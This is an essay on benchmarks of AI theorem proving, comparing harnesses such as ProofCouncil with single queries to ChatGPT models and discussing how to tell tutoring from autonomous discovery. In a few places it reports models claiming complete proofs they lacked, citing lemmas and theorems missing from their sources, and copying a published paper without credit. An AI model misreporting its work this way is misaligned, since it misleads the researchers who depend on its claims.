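*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four systems. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro at its highest thinking setting, given each problem in a single prompt that asked for a complete and rigorous proof. The other three were university harnesses. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zürich and Aarhus, mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness was also built on it, so the single-prompt results are a natural baseline for both.

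The third harness, Princeton's Momus, used Gemini 3.1 Pro and passed one problem. The Momus team reported that timeouts or a similar fault had corrupted the run. There was also no single-query Gemini result for comparison, so the score provides little evidence about harnesses.

Two or three referees read each answer and graded it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it without anyone checking the correction. The editors then decided on one grade for each answer, and the top two grades counted as a pass.

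| Problem | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one query | ProofCouncil | UCLA harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability | Minor, $13 | Minor, $49 | Minor, $189 |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor, $12 | Minor, $86 | Minor, $562 |
| 3. Probability | Reject, $16 | Minor, $712 | Reject, $637 |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject, $10 | Reject, $951 | Reject, $208 |
| 5. Random differential equations | Reject, $11 | Flawless, $313 | Reject, $642 |
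| 6. Lattices | Flawless, $11 | No answer | Flawless, $218 |
| 7. Topology | Flawless, $13 | Flawless, $44 | Minor, $480 |
| 8. Matroids | Reject, $14 | Reject, $321 | Major, $757 |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor, $8 | Minor, $36 | Minor, $516 |
| 10. Operator algebras | Major, $8 | Major, $673 | Reject, $589 |
| Passes and total cost | 5, $117 | 6, $3,186 | 5, $4,799 |

The UCLA harness passed the same five problems as the single query and cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil did better, passing Problems 3 and 5 as well as every problem the single query passed except the one ProofCouncil didn't answer.

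ProofCouncil cost $36 to $86 on each of the four problems that both it and the single query passed, and $313 to $951 on each of the other five. Three problems that it failed accounted for about 61% of the total cost.

Problem 5 is the stronger of ProofCouncil's two extra passes. The task was to prove or disprove that an equation has at most one long-run statistical equilibrium. The equation describes a quantity that spreads like heat, is constantly disturbed at random, and gets an abrupt push whenever its value is zero. ChatGPT claimed a complete proof but misquoted a theorem, treating a property that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would struggle to isolate this error. ProofCouncil's proof was correct and novel, and one intermediate result was somewhat stronger than its counterpart in the human proof. A critic inside a harness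 could plausibly catch an error like ChatGPT's, but a second query to ChatGPT might also have avoided it.

The pass on Problem 3 is harder to interpret because the people who set the problem don't know the full answer. The task is to find the probabilities p for which an inequality about weighted coin flips always holds. The setters' proof covers only values of p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they suspect that the true range extends to 1/3. ProofCouncil passed partly because it claimed less than ChatGPT. It proved the inequality for two families of fractions and gave counterexamples for nearly all values above 1/3. ChatGPT claimed to prove the inequality for the whole range up to 1/3, but it relied on two lemmas that its cited sources do not contain.

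The two systems differed in a similar way on Problem 4, which nobody passed. ChatGPT quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, which contains no such statement. ProofCouncil made some real progress and stated plainly that it had not proved the result. Both answers count as zero, although a mathematician would much prefer the second.

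Much of the progress in June came without a harness. When choosing the problems, the authors had tried them on the ordinary version of ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes, and none of these models solved any of the final ten. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed five with one query each, taking about 39 minutes on average over the nine queries with a recorded time. This jump is larger than the gain from either harness, though some of it is an effect of selection, since the organisers were looking for problems that the earlier attempts had failed to solve.

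### Six passes or seven

Accounts of ProofCouncil's June score differ. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system "six or seven" of the ten problems. The editors' verdicts show six passes, on Problems 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

The doubt comes from Problem 6, which ProofCouncil did not answer because errors on OpenAI's servers outlasted the harness's time limit. Abouzaid and colleagues think it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have earned a flawless verdict, because ChatGPT's single answer to Problem 6 was flawless and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem. In its October press release, First Proof (2026) seems to credit ProofCouncil with the seventh pass, since it says that the harness answered nine problems correctly, two more than in June.

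ProofCouncil's recorded score is six. On the nine problems that both systems answered, it led six to four. Giving both systems a pass on Problem 6 would make the score seven to five, so the lead would still be two.

### New grading rules and new systems

In June, a correct and comprehensible proof had to be graded "minor revisions" or better, however bad its writing or citations. For October, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1 and that an answer counted as correct at 0.5 or above.

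Because wrong answers could receive negative scores, a system could score higher on average by withholding answers that were likely to be wrong. For example, if a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a system with a 40% chance of being right would lose 0.2 points on average by answering, so it would do better to submit nothing.

The problems also changed, and the human proofs could now run to 12 pages instead of eight. The scores from the two batches are therefore only roughly comparable, and better models may not fully explain the rise in ChatGPT's and ProofCouncil's results.

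| System in October | Models it used | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One query per problem | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| ProofCouncil | Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Claude models (Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-6 Astra (standard and Pro) | 9 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege, a harness from Anthropic, declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. Humanize ran on Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The Humanize run cost about $2,000, and all its answers had major errors. Reviewers judged Humanize generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor Kimi K3 was tested with a single query, so we can't tell how much the harnesses affected these results.

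MerLean could call GPT-6 Astra, yet it solved three fewer problems than the baseline of a single query to that model. Over the two batches, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than the single query each time, and the UCLA harness solved the same number. Calling a strong model many times doesn't guarantee a better result than calling it once.

Ten problems are also too few to measure a two-problem lead well. In October, ProofCouncil either solved everything GPT-6 Astra did plus two more, or solved three that Astra missed and missed one that Astra solved. If the two systems were equally good, ProofCouncil would finish at least that far ahead by luck 25% of the time in the first case and 31% in the second. Adding the June results lowers those figures to 6% and 11%. That is fairly good evidence that ProofCouncil is better than one query, but it doesn't show why.

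### What the two extra problems cost

In October, GPT-6 Astra answered all ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and got two more problems right, so each extra correct answer cost $926. In June, on the nine problems both systems answered, ProofCouncil cost about $3,080 more and passed two more, or roughly $1,540 for each additional pass.

ProofCouncil became cheaper between the two batches, but the cost of a single query fell by a larger proportion. ProofCouncil cost about 30 times as much as the single query in June and 52 times as much in October.

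The $926 is small compared with the cost of an expert's time. The three mathematicians who solved Problem 5 in June spent four to five weeks on it. But First Proof warns that if good results depend on this much computation, the price could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

One ProofCouncil run cost as much as querying GPT-6 Astra 52 times on every problem. A fair test would let Astra answer each problem about that many times, have a program choose one proof, and submit only that. First Proof lists no such control for either batch, so the gain can't be credited to dialogue between models.

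Repeated queries might well have matched it. If Astra had a 5% chance per attempt of solving a problem it had missed, 52 attempts would produce at least one correct proof 93% of the time, or 41% of the time if the chance were 1%. The program would then have to pick out the correct proof from many wrong ones, which can't be done by voting. If half the money went on checking the proofs, only 26 attempts would remain, and the 93% would fall to 74% even with a perfect checker. A poor checker would do worse, and under the October rules a wrong choice could also earn a negative score.

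ProofCouncil's mix of five models from three developers is another possible explanation. One of them was GPT-6 Astra Pro, whereas the single query went to GPT-6 Astra. In June, the single query went to ProofCouncil's main model, so the June batch gives the cleaner comparison. *Continual Graph Memory* says that three of the five systems in October could also search the web, so some of the differences between them may come from reading the literature.

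The same paper, from UCLA, reports results on the June problems that seem to favour elaborate harnesses much more strongly. A plain model passed four problems, Codex passed six, another research system called Danus passed seven, and the team's new harness, Ansatz, passed all ten. But models graded these answers, one of the ten passes was for a partial result, and the totals include continued searches. The human solutions had also gone online on the same day as the problems. Human referees had given UCLA's earlier harness only five passes on the same ten problems, so Ansatz's ten is not comparable with ProofCouncil's six.

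### Open problems checked by Lean

No expert can give away the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents the benchmark as a more rigorous way to use the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions, which had become an informal measure of AI's mathematical ability. Adamczewski and Bloom wanted to address several criticisms of existing evidence, including Terence Tao's point that most of it did not come from controlled conditions.

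Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. A system gets one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and must prove or disprove it in Lean.

Lean checks are easier to repeat than refereeing and leave no room for disagreement about whether the formal proof is valid. But Lean rejects proofs with small gaps that a referee might accept. A model may also find a correct argument but fail to formalise it, perhaps because Lean's mathematical library lacks standard results that the argument needs. For this reason, Adamczewski and Bloom say that the scores may substantially understate mathematical ability.

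At launch, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. It disproved one for $218 and proved the other for $247. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none.

The software did not enforce the $300 limit accurately. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which excluded a third solution that cost $405. The correction is imperfect because Astra's budget display showed only about $160 spent when it had used $300, which may have changed how the model paced its work.

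All five models worked in the same harness, with tools for delegating work to subagents, a persistent memory, and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Adamczewski and Bloom mention that an earlier benchmark of open conjectures, OEIS Open, tested both this kind of agent and the library against a basic agent with few tools, and neither affected accuracy. FrontierMath Erdős has no version without the harness, so its results don't measure how much Lean's error messages or the subagents contribute.

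By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%) had solutions, according to Epoch AI's page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 3%, because it includes solutions from Epoch AI's own attempts with larger budgets and from anyone else, with or without AI. Outside solutions don't have to follow the benchmark's budget or its limit of one attempt. Many of the 17 came from a single OpenAI release in October of more than 700 proofs.

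### Repeated attempts at the same conjecture

Adamczewski and Bloom also let the pre-release GPT-6 Astra try many of the conjectures again. This is close to the control that First Proof lacks, because Lean can identify a correct proof without an expert. The budgets and the agent's configuration varied between attempts, so these results don't count towards the benchmark score.

| Conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
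|---|---|---|---|
| 74 (graphs that are nearly two-colourable) | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 (prime factors of sums) | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 (sets with distinct subset sums) | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 (trees inside graphs) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 (edges in graphs that avoid a pattern) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra disproved the first conjecture on Erdős's list, which dates from 1931 and which he called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős thought that the largest number in such a set of n numbers was always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that it can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough.

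Repeated attempts raised the number of solved conjectures from two to five. Astra solved two of them every time, so repetition helped only with the other three. It helped most with the last two in the table, where a single attempt would usually have failed. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, three attempts would solve a conjecture about 70% of the time.

Astra made 172 further attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, two to five at each, and solved none of them. Its average success rate on these conjectures is therefore unlikely to be above 2% per attempt. Twelve of the 63 conjectures that Astra had not solved had solutions by late October, so at least those failures reflect the limits of the model and the budget.

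The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solved conjecture. All attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solved conjecture. To get the most solutions for the money, someone would first have to work out which conjectures were worth another try.

The same model can solve a problem with different arguments on separate attempts. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of conjecture 74 and three among the four proofs of conjecture 126.

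### Work that these benchmarks don't grade

Both projects give the systems a finished question, but much of a mathematician's work goes into finding a good question, the right definition or the statement of a useful lemma. Abouzaid and colleagues consider this work at least as important as proving the result, but they have no concrete proposal for testing it. Adamczewski and Bloom also say their benchmark measures solving problems, not finding them.

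Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that a proof checked by a system such as Lean may encode a different statement from the intended one, and that the check doesn't establish that the result is new or significant. Bloom dealt with much of this by choosing the conjectures and reviewing the automatically translated statements, but that is expert work done before the test begins.

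Exposition does not affect scores in FrontierMath Erdős. First Proof graded it separately from correctness in October, and the exposition scores were poor. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition, although nine of the ten were correct. The harness did improve citations, which were adequate in seven of its answers compared with four of GPT-6 Astra's.

Bad writing makes a correct proof hard to use. In June, referees found that the systems often explained routine steps at length and the hardest ones only briefly. Several answers to Problem 2 closely followed a published paper by the problem's author without giving proper credit, and some even used the same letters as labels. The editors passed these answers because the mathematics was right, though they thought a journal would probably have rejected one of them immediately if a human had submitted it.

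The ban on human input also means that neither benchmark measures what a system can do when working with a person. Two June answers to Problem 10 and one to Problem 8 needed major revisions, which suggests that they contained ideas worth developing. One referee thought that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 10. If asking the system a few questions could cut that to an afternoon, it would matter a great deal to a working mathematician, but the answer would still count as a failure.

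## How to tell tutoring from autonomous discovery

First Proof bans human input, which avoids the problem of dividing credit. Once people take part, Lauren Williams, one of the mathematicians who set up the project, asked Scientific American, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?" Nobody can answer that exactly, but a tester can estimate how much a particular message helped, and some messages help far more than they seem to.

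Tutoring and autonomous discovery are two ends of a scale. In autonomous discovery, a model is given the problem and reaches a result with no further guidance on content. In tutoring, a person or system that knows more than the model about the answer, or about which attempts are wrong, steers the model towards the answer.

| What the other party does | Example |
|---|---|
| Knows the answer or the key idea | A critic that had read the worked solution explained Llama 4 Maverick's mistakes |
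| Says which attempts are wrong | A tester replied "wrong, try again" on a multiple-choice test |
| Names a method | A user gave GPT-5.5 Pro a related proof and told it to use the same approach |
| Picks among attempts | Dereziński and Dong kept one bound from Gemini's otherwise unusable answer |
| Decides when to stop | An answer key ended the revision as soon as GPT-3.5 was right |

A single project can involve several kinds of human help. In *first proof submissions*, OpenAI's account of its attempt at the February batch, staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful. They also asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI concedes that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports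 that experts regard five of the solutions as correct. Because staff helped, these solutions don't show what the model could have done alone.

The idea of scaffolding a learner comes from a 1976 study by David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross, who described how a tutor helped children aged three to five build a pyramid out of wooden blocks. The tutor handled the parts that were too hard for the child and left the rest to the child. The finished pyramid shows what the two could build together. To find out what the child can do alone, the tutor would have to provide another set of blocks and give no help.

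### What a hint is worth

Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, and in 60% after someone gives it a hint. The hint makes success 12 times as likely. Each doubling counts as one bit, so the hint is worth log₂(12), or about 3.6 bits. No hint on this problem could be worth more than log₂(1 / 0.05), or about 4.3 bits, because even the full solution can't raise the success rate above 100%.

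The hint's value can also be expressed as a number of unaided attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a reliable checker is available, n attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which reaches 60% at about 18 attempts. A single query in First Proof's June batch cost about $12, so 18 attempts would cost about $210.

Without a reliable checker, somebody has to find the right answer among the 18 attempts. If exactly one is right, the person who picks it supplies up to log₂ 18, or about 4.2, bits of information. That is more than the hint supplied, even though the person didn't have to suggest any ideas. Selection is therefore also guidance, but a paper that prints only the successful attempt leaves it out. The person contributes less if the model could have discarded some of the bad attempts itself.

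Small choices add up over a long conversation. Someone who picks one of four directions at five points supplies up to 10 bits of information, as much as picking one attempt out of 1,024.

This calculation is least reliable when the unaided success rate is low, because low rates are hard to measure. At a true rate of 5%, a tester who makes 20 attempts will see all of them fail 36% of the time, and may conclude that the model could not have succeeded without the hint. The result also depends heavily on this rate. If the model succeeded unaided in only 0.1% of attempts, a hint that raised this to 60% would be worth 9.2 bits, or about 916 attempts.

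### Messages that contain no mathematics

First Proof counts a proof as autonomous if no person supplied mathematical ideas or content or helped to isolate the core of the problem. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) identifies two cases that this definition leaves unclear.

In one case, a reviewer asks the model to clarify a technical point, and the model then makes its argument more rigorous. The paper leans towards calling the result autonomous, provided that the whole transcript is public and observers agree that the reviewer's messages contain no mathematics. But it also notes that knowing which point to ask about takes expertise. If a proof has ten steps and an expert asks about the seventh, the choice of step alone can supply up to 3.3 bits of information.

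The other is an expert who selects the best of several solutions. They read the February rules as allowing this, but they consider it a potentially huge advantage that has little to do with the AI's ability. Their own score benefited modestly from such selection. They ran Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, with two different base models and sent no messages while it worked. By majority expert opinion, one version solved four of the ten problems and the other solved five. They reported a score of six by taking the better answer to each problem. The two versions differed in correctness on three problems, so choosing between them supplied at most three bits of information and raised the score by one or two problems.

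### Controls

Six controls would help to show where a dialogue falls between tutoring and autonomous discovery. Researchers have tried some version of each, though often on a different kind of task or without a tutored run for comparison.

| Control | What it helps to rule out | A close example |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun without the hints, at equal cost | Extra computation explains the gain | ChatGPT later sometimes proved the Kaczmarz result without Gemini's hint |
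| Replace the hints with empty encouragement of equal length | Extra turns or longer prompts explain it | Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave debaters messages about a different question |
| Use a prompter who doesn't know the answer | The prompter leaks the answer | Dialogues on open problems |
| Fix the hints in advance | The prompter reacts to mistakes | Huang's three-prompt script |
| Test a sibling problem unaided | The model can only follow the hint | Aletheia solved three related problems in turn, though with no hint on the first |
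| Publish the whole transcript | Guidance that nobody mentions | Feng, Trinh and colleagues posted Aletheia's raw prompts and outputs |

The first two controls can greatly reduce a hint's apparent value. Suppose the conversation with the hint used as much computation as four plain attempts. Four attempts and a checker would succeed 18.5% of the time, so the hint would be worth 1.7 bits rather than 3.6. If four rounds of "keep going" raised the success rate to 30%, the content of the hint would be worth only one bit.

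Feng, Trinh and colleagues call research problems "single use", because a system rerun with internet access may find the solution once someone has published it. Evaluators should therefore run the unaided attempts before the solution is published, or without web access.

They also reran Aletheia's prompts on Gemini Deep Think, which used the same base model. Aletheia has separate parts that generate, verify and revise a solution, and the rerun tests what this structure adds. Deep Think solved 8 of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had solved, using about twice as much computation as Aletheia. With similar computation, it reproduced Aletheia's contribution to three of five research papers. The comparison favours Aletheia because it includes only problems on which Aletheia had already succeeded. It also leaves the human prompts unchanged, so it can't measure how much the people contributed.

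The case for using a prompter who doesn't know the answer goes back to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse failed when its questioner didn't know the answer, because it was reacting to small movements of the questioner's head. If the problem is open, the prompter can't give away a known answer, but an expert can still recognise a promising idea and could steer the model toward it.

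A message written in advance can't be tailored to a particular mistake. In the First Proof run, Deep Think received the same prompt for every answer from Aletheia, with instructions to check the proof and rewrite it to a professional standard. This step removed one wrong answer and led to repairs of two others. Experts later judged one of the repaired proofs correct and the other critically flawed.

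But experts can also build their advice into a harness before anyone types a message. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs through repeated variation and selection. Specialists had tried AlphaEvolve on the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one. It did better when they asked for a time-limited search that improved both the arrangement and the search method than when they asked directly for the best arrangement. The interface now guides new users towards such formulations. A transcript with one short human message may therefore include a lot of expert advice, so a tester should check that the designers finished the harness before they saw the problem.

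A child given a sibling problem remembers the first lesson, but a model in a new conversation usually doesn't. A sibling problem in the same conversation therefore tests whether the model can apply the hint elsewhere, while one in a new conversation tests whether it needed the hint.

### Scales of autonomy

Several publications from 2026 propose scales for reporting how independently an AI system worked. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, grades systems by how much people intervene in the science. Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, grade the ways a researcher can use AI. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey, and *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on the development of a language model, have their own scales. Feng, Trinh and colleagues took the idea for their scale from the levels for self-driving cars.

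| Scale | Levels | What decides the level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | 0 to 5 | How much people intervene | The system also identifies important problems and invents methods |
| Feng, Trinh and colleagues | H, C, A | Who supplied the core mathematics | The AI, with no essential human intervention |
| Zimmer and colleagues | 0 to 4 | How the researcher uses AI | An agent works for hours or days while the researcher steers and audits |
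| *AutoResearch AI* | L0 to L4 | Who controls, carries out, validates and answers for the work | The AI completes routine research without people |
| *ZGCM-1* | L1 to L5 | How independently AI performs a given task | The AI also sets research objectives |

The word "autonomous" means little unless the writer names the scale, because the same result can rank high on one scale and low on another. Aletheia calculated constants in arithmetic geometry after a person asked for them, and Feng, Trinh and colleagues give the resulting paper an A, their highest grade for autonomy. The same work would probably be at Level 1 on King's scale, because people set one bounded task and interpreted the result. *AutoResearch AI* reserves L3 and above for systems that don't need people to verify their routine work, and places current systems no higher than L2.

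A single grade for a project can also hide differences between its parts. In the work behind *ZGCM-1*, experiments and deployment reached L4, while the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithms was at L2.

The scale of Feng, Trinh and colleagues is the most useful for telling tutoring from discovery, because it is based on where the mathematics came from. It still depends on what counts as an "essential" intervention, and rerunning the system without the intervention would be one way to test that. A system can produce something trivial without help, or help to make an important discovery under close supervision, so significance should be graded separately. Feng, Trinh and colleagues grade it from 0 to 4, and King also wants autonomy reported separately from capability and significance.

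These grades usually come from people with a stake in the result. Feng, Trinh and colleagues, who work with Google DeepMind, acknowledge that AI companies gain from exaggerating what their systems did. They add that mathematicians have a similar incentive, because a larger role for AI brings a paper more attention.

### Tracing a paper idea by idea

*Extremal Chowla Sets and Their Linear Analogues* (Aliabadi, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more detailed account than a grade can. The order of an element in a finite group is the smallest number of copies of it that combine to give the identity, the group's equivalent of zero. In a Chowla set, every element's order is larger than the number of elements in the set. On a five-hour clock, for example, the four nonzero hours each have order 5, so together they form a Chowla set. The paper is about how large such sets can be, and about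 a similar question for fields, which are number systems that allow division.

The researchers used a reduced version of Google's Co-Scientist, which generates several solutions, reviews them and ranks them. An appendix divides the paper into 16 components and lists what the AI produced and what the human authors did for each. Only the numerical plots have no AI output. For most of the other components, the AI proposed a formula or an argument, and the authors checked, corrected or completed it.

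Three of the rows don't quite match other parts of the same appendix.

| Component | The AI's part in the provenance table | Elsewhere in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for the largest Chowla set | Derived it after a focused prompt | An excerpt shows the formula as a reply to the first, broad prompt |
| Definition of a Chowla subspace, the version for fields | Translated the idea from groups to fields | The first author introduced the definition in 2025, and the system retrieved the author's online question about it |
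| Upper bound on the size of a subspace | Identified the largest intermediate field as the obstacle | The human prompt asked for a bound in terms of the largest intermediate field |

The first mismatch may understate what the AI did without close guidance, while the other two overstate its originality. Because the mismatches go in both directions, they seem more likely to come from the normal difficulty of reconstructing a collaboration than from exaggeration. Aliabadi and colleagues say that the boundary between the contributions isn't always sharp, and they don't treat an estimate such as "80% from the AI" as a measurement. Readers can check only some of the rows because the logs in the paper are edited excerpts.

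The people involved seem not to have known the answers in advance, since the first author's online question had received no reply. But they met most of the other conditions for tutoring. They split the problem into smaller ones, chose frameworks, rejected wrong suggestions and decided which directions to pursue. The best outputs came after a person had identified the right intermediate problem. Sending only the two broad opening prompts many times would show how much of the paper the system could produce without that help.

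### Tao's criticism and a reply

FrontierMath Erdős partly addresses a criticism from Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, that most public evidence about AI's mathematical ability did not come from controlled conditions. Tao notes that people announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much human scaffolding and computation they used, or how much the problem overlapped with existing literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems.

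Leaving out failed attempts or human help can make a selected or tutored result look like an autonomous discovery. If a model succeeds once in 18 attempts and its developer announces only the success, readers can't tell that the other 17 failed. Checking the proof doesn't reveal those failures. Jiang and colleagues note in *From Solvers to Research* that a checked proof also doesn't show how much humans contributed, which requires separate evidence.

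Aletheia's results on Erdős problems look very different when the failures are included. Its developers ran it on 700 problems then listed as open, and it returned 212 possible solutions. Human graders could settle 200 of these and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. Nine of those 13 problems already had a solution in the literature. The other four solutions appeared to be new, though two were only partial, so 0.6% of the 700 problems yielded an apparently new result.

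Many people who build or use these systems care less about who had the idea. Bäuerle and colleagues studied 11 mathematicians who took part in more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. The mathematicians often worked out what to ask by running an experiment and changing it. On this view, steering is part of the discovery, and the AI is an instrument that experts learn to operate. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) likewise describes a workspace in which the user directs the research as it develops, rather than waiting for an autonomous run to finish. *The AI Research Assistant* (2026) reports that such collaboration can produce rigorous new results if a person stays in control.

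Liu goes further and ranks the people involved by how much they add to human understanding. Those who understand and explain a solution come first, then those who solved the problem with AI, and then, far behind, the builders of the tools. Tao also wants mathematicians to put less weight on being first and more on explaining and absorbing proofs. Tao suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if software has verified the proof.

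The reply doesn't answer Tao's criticism, which concerns what the evidence shows about AI. It is right about the value of the mathematics, since a theorem about Chowla sets is equally true whoever thought of it. But someone deciding whether a system can work without an expert needs to know how it performs without one, and successful joint work doesn't show that. Aliabadi and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that non-experts could get comparable output from vague prompts.

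## Records of experts working with models

Most accounts of experts working with models are less detailed than the appendix on Chowla sets, and few include a control run. They do record what the expert and the model each contributed. In some, the expert writes the whole proof and the model only supplies ideas, while in others the expert types one sentence and waits for the model's answer.

### Ideas from the model, proof by the expert

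OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025) describes how Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, used GPT-5 in his second attempt at a proof, having failed years earlier. The problem concerns a faster version of gradient descent that Yurii Nesterov published in 1983. Gradient descent is the standard way to minimise a function by repeatedly stepping downhill, and Nesterov's version adds momentum to the steps. For decades nobody could fully explain why the momentum doesn't make the method unstable.

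The proof took about 12 hours over three days and nearly a dozen approaches. GPT-5 proposed arguments, often with mistakes, and Ryu checked each one and dropped those that looked hopeless. The approach that worked began with GPT-5's suggestion for restructuring the equations behind Nesterov's method. The suggestion was wrong as written, but Ryu noticed something useful in its structure, developed it without the model, tested it with targeted questions and wrote the final proof himself.

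GPT-5 suggested several of the key steps but couldn't assemble them into a proof. Ryu supplied up to 3.6 bits of information by choosing one of 12 approaches, and he also had to repair the one he chose. The model's speed mattered too. Ryu thinks the work could have taken him weeks alone, but says he would have given up after three days.

He also got better results when he asked GPT-5 to check an argument in a new chat instead of the same one. This fits the experiments in which a model's earlier replies lowered its later scores.

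Ryu's preprint names GPT-5 in the title and abstract and explains the model's contributions throughout. OpenAI's account gives the number of hours and approaches but not the number of messages, and it quotes none of the prompts.

*Accelerating mathematical research with language models* describes a similar division of labour with GPT-5-Pro, and presents the record of the interaction as its main contribution. The lemma approximates the effect of replacing a function with the largest convex function below it, for functions close to a strictly convex one. GPT-5-Pro suggested useful directions and proved some of the intermediate results, so it did more of the proving than GPT-5 did for Ryu. The human author still had to supervise it closely and correct subtle mistakes. Such corrections count as tutoring even when the expert has no proof yet.

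### Telling the model why it is wrong

*The QMA Singularity* (Aaronson, 2025) describes a shorter exchange about one step of a paper Aaronson wrote with Freek Witteveen on the limits of quantum proof systems. The step involves a large matrix whose entries depend on a parameter θ. The two researchers had to show that the matrix's largest eigenvalue couldn't start near 0 and then stay extremely close to 1 for long as θ changed.

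GPT-5 Thinking replied after five minutes with a confident answer that Aaronson could see was wrong. He explained how he knew, and it tried again. After a few such rounds, within half an hour, it suggested adding up 1/(1 − λ) over all the eigenvalues λ. An eigenvalue of 0.5 contributes 2 to this sum and one of 0.999999 contributes a million, so the sum shows how close the largest eigenvalue is to 1. The sum is also a ratio of polynomials whose degree stays manageable as θ changes. The researchers could check that this worked.

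Aaronson knew why the early attempts had failed but not what would succeed, and the model produced a function that specialists in a neighbouring field already used. In the comments, Sasho Nikolov pointed out that Batson, Spielman and Srivastava had used the same function to control how close a largest eigenvalue gets to 1, so a colleague who knew that work could also have supplied the idea. Another commenter, Phillip Harris, proposed a simpler function, which Aaronson thinks also solves one of the paper's open problems.

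It's unclear whether the corrections steered GPT-5 towards the idea or just made it try again. The post summarises the exchange without reproducing it, and commenters asked for the transcript and the opening prompt.

### Questions the experts had already answered

Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, collect case studies from several sciences, with transcripts where possible. In some, the expert already knew the answer and wanted to see whether the model could find it.

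Sébastien Bubeck, who works at OpenAI, chose a recent paper on how large the steps of gradient descent can be if each step must lower the function by no more than the step before. The paper's first version proved that step sizes up to 1/L meet this condition, where L measures how quickly the function's slope can change, and that step sizes above 1.75/L can violate it. The second version proved that 1.75/L is the exact limit.

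Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a research paper and asked it to improve the condition. After 17 and a half minutes, it returned a correct proof for steps up to 1.5/L, which covers two-thirds of the gap. Bubeck sent no follow-up message, so this was a single-turn test. The collection prints the entire exchange, and Bubeck inspected the model's reasoning to make sure it hadn't searched the web for the newer version.

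The request did contain a small hint, because it asked for an improvement to a theorem that Bubeck knew could be improved, which a researcher with an open question wouldn't know. But this was the first paper Bubeck tried, so he didn't pick one success out of a series of failures. Bubeck and colleagues add that OpenAI's internal models, thinking for a few hours, derived the full 1.75/L without seeing the paper. Those were different models with more time, but their success shows that the proof in the paper's first version wasn't essential.

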